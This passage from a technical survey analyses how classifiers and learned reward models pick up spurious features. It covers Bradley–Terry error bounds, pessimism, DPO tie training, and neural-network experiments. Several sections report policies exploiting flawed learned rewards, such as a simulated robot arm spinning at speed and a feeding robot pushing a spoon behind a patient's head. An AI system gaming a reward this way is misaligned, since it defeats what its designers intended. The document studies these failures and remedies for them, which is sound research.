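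Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and ½ in the second. Apart from noise, the first phase produces the classifiers μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + ½μ_s. The condition on average scores requires v₁ + ½v₂ = 0, so the algorithm picks v₂ = 1 and v₁ = −½. The combined classifier is then ½μ_c, which has no spurious component. The negative v₁ also subtracts part of what the first classifier memorised, which lowers the margins of some training examples and can cause them to be misclassified.

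The second phase chooses only two numbers, so the algorithm cannot satisfy the condition by memorising examples. However, it needs environment labels, and the environments must differ enough in θ for it to identify the spurious direction. The guarantee assumes a difference of more than 0.1.

In simulations, Wald and colleagues used 800 examples from an environment with θ = 1 and 100 from one with θ = 0, with a spurious direction twice as long as the intended one. If w is the simple average of these examples, the ratio of w·μ_s to w·μ_c is about 4 × 800/900 = 3.6, so w would fail badly at θ = −1. They also tested five established methods for learning invariant classifiers, which were considerably more robust than ordinary training when there were few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, these methods began to fit the training data perfectly and lost that advantage. The two-phase algorithm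 did not fit the data perfectly, and it stayed robust.

The Waterbirds experiment had a narrower goal: to make a classifier miss one of the two bird classes at similar rates on land and water backgrounds. Penalizing the difference worked for an ordinary linear classifier with few random features, but stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit its training data perfectly. With the two-phase method, the penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20% at every model size. The gain is modest, but this version reused the same images in both phases, so it lacked the protection of separate data.

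Bayat and colleagues also use held-out predictions, but their method needs no group or environment labels. They train two networks on different halves of the training set and have each predict the labels of the other half. A network cannot have memorised the minority examples in the half it did not train on, so its mistakes there reveal the examples for which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. They then train the final model with a loss that gives those examples more weight. Without any group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, but only from 67.2% to 68.1% on CivilComments. An earlier method based on the same kind of held-out mistakes reached 88.1%, 89.1% and 72.2% on these datasets, so most of the benefit seems to come from the held-out predictions rather than the new loss.

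### Margin maximisation or perfect fitting

Puli and colleagues blame the preference for large margins, while Wald and colleagues blame perfect fitting itself, and each group is right about the data it describes.

In the linear problem that Puli and colleagues study, fitting the training data perfectly is harmless in itself. The designer's classifier fits every training example, and when there are fewer features than examples, a learner can find it by requiring equal margins. The failure comes from accepting any margin of at least 1 and then choosing the shortest weight vector.

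That remedy is not available in the settings Wald and colleagues construct. With more dimensions than examples, many weight vectors give every example the same margin. The shortest separates the data with a normalised margin large enough for the theorem to apply, so its robust error is at least ½. Changing the training method so that it selects a different separating classifier cannot help, because the data contain too little information to identify the right one.

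Deep networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so they are closer to the second case. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal-margin classifiers are not unique in that case. Their experiments with large networks also used weight decay and early stopping, so the gains could come from equal margins, from stopping short of a perfect fit, or from both.

Puli and colleagues' results for ordinary training are just as ambiguous. On CelebA, only two of the eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay brought worst-group accuracy above 60%, whereas every equal-margin loss brought it above 70% with all eight. The best ordinary model came from the 13th pass through the data, with a high learning rate and strong weight decay. Its loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. They take the similar losses as a sign of similar margins. But a loss of 0.4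 is also far from a perfect fit, so Wald and colleagues' explanation would predict the same success.

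## Reward functions learned from comparisons

A classifier that relies on the wrong feature mislabels some of its inputs. The same mistake in a learned reward function can do more damage, because developers train a policy to produce the outputs that score highest, and those outputs may be very different from the training data. Developers usually learn reward functions from pairwise comparisons, so the damage depends on which directions of weight space the comparisons test and whether the policy's outputs vary only along those directions.

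### What a set of comparisons measures

With a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry likelihood depends on two outputs A and B only through the difference between their features, z = φ(A) − φ(B). (Papers on preference learning usually write θ for the weights w.) How well n comparisons test each direction therefore depends on the covariance matrix of the differences, taken around zero:

Σ = (z₁z₁ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ)/n

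For any direction v, vᵀΣv is the average of (v·z)² over the compared pairs. If this average is zero, v is a null direction. Swapping A and B leaves Σ unchanged, so Σ does not depend on which output the judges prefer, and a developer can compute it before collecting any judgements.

Suppose the two features are helpfulness and length, and in every compared pair one answer is one unit more helpful and one unit longer than the other. Every difference is then (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If 73% of judges prefer the more helpful, longer answer, the data imply that w₁ + w₂ = 1. The designer's weights (1, 0) fit the data, but so do the minimum-norm weights (½, ½), under which length counts as much as helpfulness.

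Real reward models have far more directions to test. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the feature vector has 4,096 entries for the language model LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The number of comparisons can exceed the number of directions they cover. A judge who ranks four answers produces six comparisons, but at most three of the six feature differences are linearly independent.

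### The error bound

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights ŵ satisfy

‖ŵ − w*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f, where f = C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here d is the number of features, B is an assumed limit on the length of the weights, C is a constant and λ is a small positive number that the analyst chooses. The norm on the left is ‖v‖_(Σ+λI) = √(vᵀΣv + λ‖v‖²). Without the λ term, it equals the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences over the compared pairs, and it is only a *seminorm* because it is zero for every null direction.

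The bound therefore guarantees accuracy on pairs like those in the data. Along a null direction, only λ‖v‖² remains on the left-hand side, and the bound allows an error of about B however large n becomes, which is no tighter than what the analyst assumed at the start.

The constant γ reflects how informative each judgement is. If the largest possible reward difference is R, then γ = 1/(2 + eᴿ + e⁻ᴿ). When judges are almost unanimous, their answers barely distinguish a large reward difference from a very large one. Raising R from near 0 to 4 lowers γ from 0.25 to 0.018, so the bound requires about 200 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

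A policy is concerned with the value of particular outputs. Let g be an output's *gain*, meaning its features minus those of some reference output. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error in its estimated value:

|g·(ŵ − w*)| ≤ f × u(g), where u(g) = √(gᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹g).

The uncertainty factor u(g) is large when g points in a direction that the comparisons rarely tested. In the example, Σ has variance 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). With λ = 0.01, a gain of (5, 5) lies entirely along the tested direction, and its factor is √(50/2.01), or about 5. A gain of (0, 10) splits into 5 × (1, 1) and 5 × (−1, 1), and the second part lies along the untested direction, so its factor is √(50/2.01 + 50/0.01), or about 71.

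The weights (½, ½) give both gains a reward of 5. The designer's weights give the first gain a reward of 5 and the second, which is only padding, a reward of 0.

### Why optimisation exposes errors that held-out comparisons miss

Held-out comparisons from the same source also have differences of (1, 1), so (½, ½) predicts them exactly as well as (1, 0) does. The error appears only when a policy can change the features separately. Suppose one unit of helpfulness takes as much effort as four units of length. The effort needed for five units of helpfulness would earn a learned reward of 2.5, but the same effort could add 20 units of length and earn 10, so optimisation selects the added length.

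The direction need not be completely untested. Zhu and colleagues construct a choice among four actions, described by two features, with true weights (−1, 0.1). (They include a third feature, but it is zero for every action.)

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which test only the second weight. The remaining one is between a₂ and a₃ and provides the only evidence about the first weight. Judges are noisy, and the judge has a 27% chance of preferring a₂, the worse action, in this comparison. If so, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the first weight is positive, and the policy picks a₁ or a₂, losing at least 1 compared with a₄.

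Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their written proof assumes more than 500 comparisons, but the misleading judgement has the same effect at almost any sample size. For large n the expected loss is about 0.27. Further comparisons of a₁ with a₂ don't reduce it, because they give no information about the first weight.

Tien and colleagues showed the same problem in simulated robots in 2022. They trained small neural networks on 52,326 comparisons, labeled using a known true reward, and then trained policies on the learned rewards. The three tasks were touching a target with a robot arm (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

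| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so poor reinforcement learning does not explain these failures. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one scored 3.4.

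The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun as fast as it could, reaching speeds that the comparisons had never included. In the training data, speed had a slight positive correlation with reward, and the network gave it a slight positive weight. A small weight on a feature that varies little in the data hardly affects held-out accuracy. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a feature with a standard deviation of 1 typically changes a score by 0.1, but a policy that can raise that feature to 100 gains 10.

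In Feeding, the true reward depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The learned reward used the signed difference in position, which tracks the distance while the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in most training runs. So the robot pushed the spoon towards and then behind the patient's head. The learned reward for Itch Scratching had a similar error and also rewarded movement in two joints, so the robot circled the end of its arm near the itch. Adding a feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance, which suggests that the network had failed to compute this feature from its inputs.

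The 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs among only 324 runs. In Feeding, success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set. In Reacher, success rose only from 4% to 10%, and the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of policy performance. In experiments with noisy judges, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

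### Pessimism

One remedy is to penalise outputs whose value is uncertain. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues considers every weight vector that the error bound allows and scores a policy by its lowest possible value. For a policy whose average gain is g, this equals

ŵ·g − f × u(g).

The next table applies the formula to the helpfulness example. With unlimited data and both B and C equal to 1, f equals √λ, which is 0.1.

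| Gain (helpfulness, length) | True reward | Learned reward | Uncertainty factor | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 10) | 0 | 5 | 71 | −2.1 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 5 | 71 | −2.1 |

The pessimistic policy picks (5, 5) and avoids the padding. But it scores (10, 0), the best answer by the designer's weights, as low as the padded answer, because it avoids the open direction without identifying which way along it is better.

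The guarantee has the same limit. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy loses at most about 2f × u(g*), where g* is the gain of the best policy. This bound is 1 if (5, 5) is the best available answer and 14 if (10, 0) is available, although the actual loss in the second case is 5.

In the four-action problem, pessimism works because the best action lies in a well-tested direction. With a₃ as the reference, the uncertainty factor is close to 1 for a₄ and √n for a₂. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, the penalty on a₄ disappears as data accumulate, while the penalty on a₂ remains. The loss falls in proportion to 1/√n.

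The choice of reference matters because comparisons determine only differences in value. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them tests only the second weight, so the first action's value is well determined relative to the other action but completely uncertain relative to zero. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

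Language-model developers usually achieve something similar by penalising the policy for diverging from the model it started as. Zhu and colleagues offer their analysis as a rationale for this penalty. To see when the penalty works, suppose the helpfulness and length of the starting model's answers are normally distributed, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. With a penalty of strength τ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy for reward weights w shifts the average features by Sw/τ, where S is the covariance matrix of the two features in the starting model's answers. Even a reward for length alone, with w = (0, 1), then raises average helpfulness by 0.9/τ and average length by 1/τ.

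The penalty makes the policy lengthen its answers mainly by making them more helpful, since the starting model's longer answers tend to be more helpful. This depends on the correlation between length and helpfulness persisting in the new answers. A weak penalty lets the average move many standard deviations from its starting point, where the assumption of a normal distribution is least reliable.

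Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply pessimism to a reward model's internal representation. They observed that answers which exploited the reward model were consistently outliers in this representation, compared with answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. They measure an answer's distance from those earlier answers using the *Mahalanobis distance*, which has the same form as u(g) but uses the covariance of the earlier answers. They prove that penalising this distance is equivalent to a pessimistic objective.

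The reward model also compresses its representation to discard information that does not help predict preferences. This can remove irrelevant details, but it can also keep an unintended feature that predicts preferences well in training. If differences in helpfulness and length are perfectly correlated, both features predict the judges' choices equally well, so compression may keep length and discard helpfulness.

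Pessimism can also fail in practice if the policy can exploit the measure of uncertainty. Tien and colleagues penalised their policies for leaving the training distribution, using a neural network to estimate how far they had moved. Performance got worse, which they attribute to the extra freedom that the second network gave the policy.

### Comparisons that separate the features

Zhu and colleagues also note that a developer can use the error bound to decide which comparisons to collect next. The developer would choose the pair whose feature difference has the largest uncertainty factor. In the helpfulness example, another comparison with a difference of (1, 1) has a factor of about 1, while one with a difference of (1, −1) has a factor of 14, so the developer would choose a pair in which one answer is more helpful and the other is longer.

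The judges' answers to such pairs resolve the ambiguity. If 73% prefer the helpful answer, then w₁ − w₂ = 1, which together with w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives (1, 0). An even split gives (½, ½), and 27% gives (0, 1). With fifty independent judgements, the standard error is about six percentage points, small enough to distinguish these cases fairly well. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which feature is spurious, but the judges must respond to the intended feature.

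*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests this approach on six small grid-world tasks with built-in spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. Successful runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

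Chen and colleagues' method selects the run whose place in a ranking would be most informative about the reward network's weights, then finds that place by comparing the run with others already ranked. On a task with lava to avoid, the method achieved an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning, mainly because its learned reward depended less often on the spurious feature instead of the goal. Each result averages only five training runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Two existing methods that choose individual pairs of runs to compare were often indistinguishable from standard preference learning.

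All these methods selected from a fixed collection of runs. If no pair in the collection separates the features, someone has to create one.

### Whether unlimited comparisons remove the spurious weight

If Σ has no null directions, the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, and their true weight on the spurious feature is zero, then the error bound implies that the learned weight on that feature goes to zero as comparisons accumulate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists many papers that establish results of this kind. However, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, appear to prove that preference learning generally puts weight on spurious features even with unlimited data.

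*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward of a response, where π and π_ref are the response's probabilities under the new and original models, and β is a constant. If the logarithm of each probability is linear in fixed features, apart from a normalising term, DPO is logistic regression on feature differences.

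Their Theorem 4.1 replaces the logistic loss with a quadratic approximation that is accurate for small reward differences. The weights, measured as changes from the original model, then solve

Σw = (2/β)μ,

where μ is the average feature difference between the preferred and the rejected response. Moya and colleagues identify two sources of spurious weight. One is a *mean bias*, where preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average. The other is *leakage*, where differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in the intended ones. If either is present, they prove, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero.

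The standard case is one of the exceptions, however. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with weights w* and the reward differences are small, then μ = ½Σw*. The equation gives w = w*/β, so a feature with no weight in the judges' preferences gets no weight in the model. Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and judges care only about the first. Then μ is proportional to (1, 0.9). In the paper's formula, the mean bias contributes 4.7 to the spurious weight and the leakage contributes −4.7, in matching units, so they cancel. If the differences are normally distributed, the two terms cancel however large the differences are, even if the better response always wins.

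With two features of variance 1 and correlation α, the spurious weight is nonzero only if μ₂ differs from αμ₁, meaning that the preferred responses have more or less of the spurious feature than their advantage in the intended feature explains. This could happen if careful writers write answers that are both longer and better in ways that φ does not record. It is the comparison version of an earlier problem, in which a spurious feature adds real information about the label. More data from the same source do not remove this association, so the paper's conclusion holds whenever the association exists. Ridge penalties, large differences with other distributions and limited training can also leave some spurious weight.

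The cancellation also means that removing only the mean bias can be a mistake. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds pairs whose labels are chosen to cancel the average difference in style, and reports that leakage remains. If such a correction set μ₂ to zero in the example above and left Σ unchanged, the weights would be proportional to (1, −0.9), so the model would penalise the style it used to favour.

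### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding *ties*, which are pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features, with the winner chosen at random. If m is the difference in reward between the two responses, the expected loss on a tie is

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m),

which is smallest at m = 0. Training on ties therefore reduces the weights on whatever distinguishes the two responses. In the helpfulness example, a tie has a difference of (0, 1) and an even split between winners, which requires w₂ = 0. Together with w₁ + w₂ = 1, this gives the designer's weights.

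If the ordinary comparisons contain an association that the intended features do not explain, ties shrink the spurious weight but do not eliminate it. Under simplifying assumptions, the new weight is at most

sV/(sV + (1 − s)V_tie)

times the old one, where s is the share of ordinary comparisons, and V and V_tie are the variances of the spurious differences in ordinary pairs and ties. With 25% ties and five times the variance, the factor is 0.375.

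The main test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating were among the features that determined which hotel was better. Spurious features, such as building age and lobby size, had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training. The team's blog post, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, also gives results for ties that differed little in the spurious features.

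| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, small spurious differences | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, large spurious differences | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties add the same amount of data, so the extra examples alone cannot explain the gap between 77% and 87%. In a separate experiment with a neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed around 25% as the number of ordinary comparisons rose from 2,000 to 128,000. With 25% ties, accuracy reached about 70%.

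The practical difficulty with ties is finding responses that are equally good. One reader of the post objected that developers often cannot observe true quality and can only judge it more carefully. The team agreed that ties cannot correct errors in that careful judgement, although they can reduce reliance on features that mislead only hasty judges. Developers can instead compare a better response with a worse one that has more of the spurious feature. According to the post, such pairs are more effective per example, but developers can construct them only for features they can name and measure. Ties also work on unnamed features, as long as the tied responses happen to differ in them.

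In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on ordinary comparisons, then select the ties whose options it rewards most unequally, since a tie whose options already have equal rewards produces no gradient. Unlike choosing the most uncertain comparison, this rule depends on the weights the model has learned as well as on which directions the data have tested. They prove that, under a Gaussian model of the ties, the rule gives the largest expected reduction in spurious reliance, to first order, of any rule that uses only these reward differences.

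In one of their tests, which concerned style, the training data paired safe and unsafe responses, with the safe one always preferred. The researchers inserted different numbers of an emoji into each response, usually more into the safe one in training and fewer in the test. Each tie paired a safe response with the same response without its emojis. Accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones. On a version of the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

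The researchers created the spurious features in all these tests, so they knew how to construct ties. Ordinary preference data are harder to correct because no one has separated style from quality. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if most preferred responses are detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry reward model may raise the weight on these features for all prompts, including those where they are irrelevant. In mathematics, for example, the amount of detail in a solution can serve as a proxy for its correctness, which is harder to check.

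*Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses an existing set of comparisons in which surface cues predict the preferred response. It estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the reward model's loss on each part of the RM-Bench benchmark. It then chooses weights that should reduce the model's reliance on the cues, and retrains the model. Reweighting can amplify pairs that separate style from quality only if the data already contains such pairs.

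### Demonstrations and hand-written rewards

Learning a reward from demonstrations involves the same ambiguity. In *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, the demonstrator chooses a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Zhu and colleagues treat this choice as a comparison among everything the demonstrator could have done, so the likelihood again depends only on differences in features. A writer who chooses not to pad an answer therefore provides evidence about the weight on length. If every route to the coin in CoinRun also ends at the right end of the level, a player provides no evidence about the weight on reaching that end.

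*Inverse reward design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats a reward function written by a designer as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, so the only evidence about the true weights is the behaviour that different candidate rewards would produce there. This is why the weight on lava remained uncertain in the earlier robot example. The worst-case planner in that example plans pessimistically, and it avoids the pot of gold for the same reason it avoids the lava. Asking the designer to compare a short route across lava with a longer one around it would show whether crossing is worse than the detour.

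## Tests in neural networks, language models and agents

The linear results assume that the features are given, but a neural network has to learn its own. Some of the linear predictions still hold almost unchanged in neural networks, and others fail.

### Feature scale

By 2021, researchers had two names for networks' tendency to rely on one predictive feature and neglect others. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency to learn features that a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can use, even when a more complex feature predicts the label just as well. According to *gradient starvation*, the theory behind spectral decoupling, a feature that reduces the loss early in training leaves too little gradient for the network to learn other features.

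That theory gives each feature a single strength, which combines how reliably it predicts the label and how easily a model can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied these two properties separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated an intended and a spurious feature, each normally distributed around a mean that depended on the label. They then embedded the features along random directions in a 100-dimensional input. The sign of the intended feature matched the label in 90% of examples. When the spurious feature was equally predictive, the two features had opposite signs in about 12% of examples.

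The features are far from collinear, so 3,200 training examples should be enough to determine each feature's weight. Linear theory then predicts that a feature's scale will hardly matter, because regression without a penalty offsets a change of units by changing the weight. As predicted, linear models relied on the spurious feature little more than the statistically optimal classifier would. The prediction failed for networks with even one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units. When two features were equally predictive, these networks relied more on the larger one. If the spurious feature was large enough, they relied more on it even when it predicted the label less well. This bias toward larger features was stronger in deeper networks.

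Hermann and colleagues also prove that very wide linear networks are insensitive to feature scale, while very wide ReLU networks are sensitive to it. The linear half of this proof is weaker evidence than their experiments because it assumes very little variation within each class, which makes the features almost collinear. In that limit, their formula makes each feature's contribution to the linear network's output proportional to the square of its scale, as in the minimum-norm solution. Their measure of sensitivity doesn't detect this dependence because it compares the network's function before and after a rescaling, and under the approximation a linear network can learn only one function, up to a constant multiple.

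In images, the number of pixels that a feature covers corresponds to its scale. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. The network relied more on the circle's colour as the circle grew, and could rely more on it than on the square's colour even when it predicted the label less reliably. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the network's recognition of birds shown against the wrong background.

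### Which feature comes first

In the four-point problem, gradient descent puts weight on the spurious feature early and never removes it, although the feature's relative influence fades (statistical skew). In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) looked for the same pattern in networks that have to discover both features. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. In one version, the intended feature was the product of ten of these numbers and the spurious feature was the product of four others. The two features agreed in 90% of examples.

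The network showed the same pattern, learning the spurious feature first and keeping it after learning the intended one. Even when the two features agreed on 99% of examples, it eventually computed the intended feature perfectly. The spurious feature delayed this, most of all when it was simple, but also when it was nearly as complex as the intended one. The delay changed little with the correlation up to a threshold, then rose sharply. The linear model behaves similarly, since minority examples have little effect until a time proportional to 1/(1 − p), which grows steeply only as p approaches 1.

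In the network, a separate group of neurons specialised in each of the two features, which linear theory could not have predicted. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining the last layer helps mainly by reducing the weights on the neurons specialised in the spurious feature.

The order of learning is less reliable than this example suggests. Qiu and colleagues also used *staircase* functions, which a network can learn in steps from simple terms to complex ones, and found that the network learned parts of both features at the same time. Just Train Twice and similar methods rely on an early model having learned only the spurious feature, so they fail completely in a case that Qiu and colleagues constructed.

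In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved part of this account. Each input consists of d numbers equal to +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. Neither of these two numbers is correlated with the label by itself, so no weighted sum of the inputs can represent the rule. The third number is the spurious feature, and it equals the label in a fraction p of the examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, using fresh batches of examples.

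Training goes through three phases. In the table, η is the step size and θ is the size of the starting weights.

| Phase | Number of steps, up to a constant | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Each neuron's weight on the spurious input takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | The spurious weights grow exponentially, until the network's output almost always has the sign of the spurious input |
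| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | Growth of the spurious weights slows, and growth of the XOR weights almost stops |

Both kinds of weight grow by a similar percentage per step in phase Ib, but the spurious weights have a large head start because their gradient contains a constant term that is larger by a factor of about √d. In phase II, the majority examples already have large margins and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The network could learn the XOR rule from the minority examples, but there are too few of them.

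By the end of training, accuracy is at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ on the majority group and at most d⁻ᶜ on the minority group, where c is a positive constant. As d grows, the network therefore gets nearly all of the majority right and nearly all of the minority wrong. Training lasts about as long as the network would need to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

The linear results suggested that having to discover the intended feature would not protect a network from a spurious one. The theorem supports this, and the failure is much worse than in the linear case. In the four-point problem, the intended feature starts with the larger gradient, and the classifier gets every minority example right from the first step. In the XOR problem, the intended feature starts with a much smaller gradient than the spurious one, and the classifier gets almost all minority examples wrong.

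The result depends on an extreme correlation, with a minority share that shrinks faster than 1/log d. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a large enough minority, the spurious weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR rule around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly. It still kept the spurious feature in separate neurons, as Qiu and colleagues had found.

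The simplified calculation follows one neuron. Without the XOR signal, the spurious contribution to the score settles at ln(p/(1 − p)), as it would in a logistic classifier trained only on the spurious feature. A small XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate 2p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)). Starting from 0.01, the XOR weight overtakes the spurious weight after a time (steps multiplied by step size) of about 13 if the minority share, 1 − p, is 10%, 59 if it is 1% and 404 if it is 0.1%. For small minorities, the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the minority share. This fits with the eventual success that Qiu and colleagues saw at 99% agreement, because they trained for longer than the limited run the theorem covers.

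### Adam and stochastic gradient descent

When features are collinear, Adam gives them all the same weight, whereas gradient descent gives larger ones more weight. If Adam's ℓ∞ bias carries over to neural networks, Adam should rely less than SGD on strong spurious features.

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on points in a plane. The negative class is one cluster on the left, and the positive class is two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. The horizontal coordinate x₁ separates the classes fairly well by itself. The vertical coordinate x₂ also helps, but only through its distance from zero, which a linear classifier cannot use.

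They prove that every neuron in a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, so the resulting classifier is linear and ignores x₂. They also analyse a version of Adam without momentum, which uses only the sign of each gradient and so moves both weights of a neuron by the same amount, however small the vertical gradient is. Neurons that push the output towards the positive class therefore end up pointing diagonally, half of them upwards and half downwards, and the network learns a bent boundary. Under further conditions on the clusters, the rule sign(3x₁ + |x₂|), whose boundary has this bent shape, makes fewer errors than sign(x₁).

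The linear theory describes the same mechanism. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the margin. Simulations with limited data and the logistic loss, still with fixed output weights, gave similar boundaries. The gain in accuracy was small, between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Both coordinates are real evidence about the class, so the theorem shows that Adam uses more features. Experiments are needed to test whether this helps against spurious features.

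Vasudeva and colleagues ran several experiments. In one, images of the digit 0 had a small red patch in the corner and images of 1 and 2 had a green one, and the colours were swapped in the test images. In another, called Dominoes, the top half of each image was a digit that agreed with the label 95% of the time, and the bottom half was a car or a truck that always determined the label. They also used the staircase functions of Qiu and colleagues, with a single input as the spurious feature.

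| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patches, accuracy with colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Dominoes, accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes, worst group with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Dominoes, worst group after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Staircase functions, test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious feature.

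These results are in the direction that linear theory predicts. The patch result fits especially well if the patch is a few strong pixels and the digit is many weaker ones, since equal weights favour a feature that is spread over many inputs. But linear theory also predicts that Adam will do worse than gradient descent when the spurious feature is the weaker one. These benchmarks don't test that case, because their spurious features are all easy to learn. Adam's advantage on Dominoes is also of limited use, because it still misclassifies about six in seven of the worst group's images.

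### Perfectly confounded text

Exact collinearity is rare in image benchmarks but easy to create in text. If every training passage is either Spanish code or English prose, a classifier can separate the two by language or by content. In 2026, researchers tested which feature a classifier learns in such cases, mainly on the language model Qwen3-1.7B. They built 663 usable pairs from 37 two-valued features, such as Spanish or English, confident or hedged, and true or false. They trained on each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then Spanish prose against English code), which gave 1,326 tests. In each test, they used the held-out combinations to determine which feature the classifier had learned.

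For a linear probe on the model's average activations, the collinear theory makes a definite prediction. Suppose that one feature shifts the activations by +u or −u, depending on its value, and the other shifts them by +v or −v. The two training classes then lie at u + v and −u − v from the centre, and a strongly regularised probe points roughly along the line between them, u + v. A passage on which the features disagree lies at u − v, so its score is proportional to

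(u + v)·(u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖².

The feature with the larger shift determines the sign of the score, which is the difference between two numbers that each depend on only one feature. With shifts of length 1 and c, the score is proportional to 1 − c², as in the squared-scale rule.

The researchers tested whether one number per feature could predict the results, as chess ratings predict games. They fitted these *feature strengths* to all the pairs but one, then predicted the remaining pair. The strengths predicted the winner in 96.5% of cases for probes and 92.4% for *fine-tuning*, in which training updates the whole model. They explained 85% of the variance in the winning margin for probes and 74% for fine-tuning. The probe strengths also closely followed the size of the shift in activations, as the formula requires.

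Fine-tuning follows the formula less closely. One number per feature still works well, but the average shift in activations predicts that number less well. For example, a short planted string hardly changes the average over a passage, but the model learns it easily during fine-tuning. The shift at the final token, just before the model answers, predicted fine-tuning strength better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.63 for the passage average.

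Features present throughout a passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters by digits, were among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and the writer's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on data in which the lies also differ in style will probably learn the style. The ranking was similar in models from other families. It also largely predicted which feature a reward model would learn when quality and style varied together, and which one a model would learn from preference training with DPO. In a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, especially harmful advice.

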